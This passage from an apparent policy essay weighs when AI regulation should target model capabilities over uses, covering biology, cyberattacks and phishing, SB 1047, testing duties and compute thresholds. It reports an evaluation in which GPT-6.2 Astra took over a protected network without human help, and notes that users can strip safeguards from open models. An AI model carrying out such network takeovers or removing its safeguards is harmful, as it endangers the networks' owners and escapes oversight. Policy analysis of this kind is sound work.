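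The second condition is harder to establish. Everyone agrees that an attack would be severe, but the evidence that models make one more likely is mixed, because models from mid-2025 helped novices much more with written biology problems than with laboratory work. Wang and colleagues think physical obstacles, such as obtaining dangerous materials, probably remain, and they want regulators to consider every step that leads to an attack. Checking orders for biological materials could stop an attacker whichever model they used.

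For cyberattacks, it is less clear that rules about uses are impractical, but there is much better evidence that the technology itself creates the danger. Laws against hacking, together with better defences, already do some good, and people can repair the damage from most attacks. Rules about uses are least practical against attackers in countries that won't prosecute them. The evidence about the technology includes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra took over a protected network without human help in all 12 runs. Wang and colleagues object that SB 1047 would have required developers to judge harm without considering users and organisations, but there was no user to consider in that test.

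Phishing fails the third condition, because a rule strict enough to prevent it would also block ordinary emails.

For weapons and cyberattacks, the third condition depends on what the rule requires. A duty to test a model and report the results blocks no legitimate use and falls on only a few companies. Building a realistic test can take months, but that burden is small compared with the harm from a successful attack on a power grid. The case for such a duty is therefore strong, even though the evidence on biology is unsettled. A computation threshold is a reasonable way to decide which companies must start testing, provided that regulators can add models below it and excuse those that turn out to be harmless.

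A rule against releasing any model that passed AISI's hardest test would need much stronger evidence, because it would have kept GPT-6.2 Astra from programmers, scientists and the security teams who could use it to repair their own networks. Requiring safeguards against misuse is a less drastic option for models that a company runs on its own computers. This requirement would be less effective for open models, because users can remove the safeguards.
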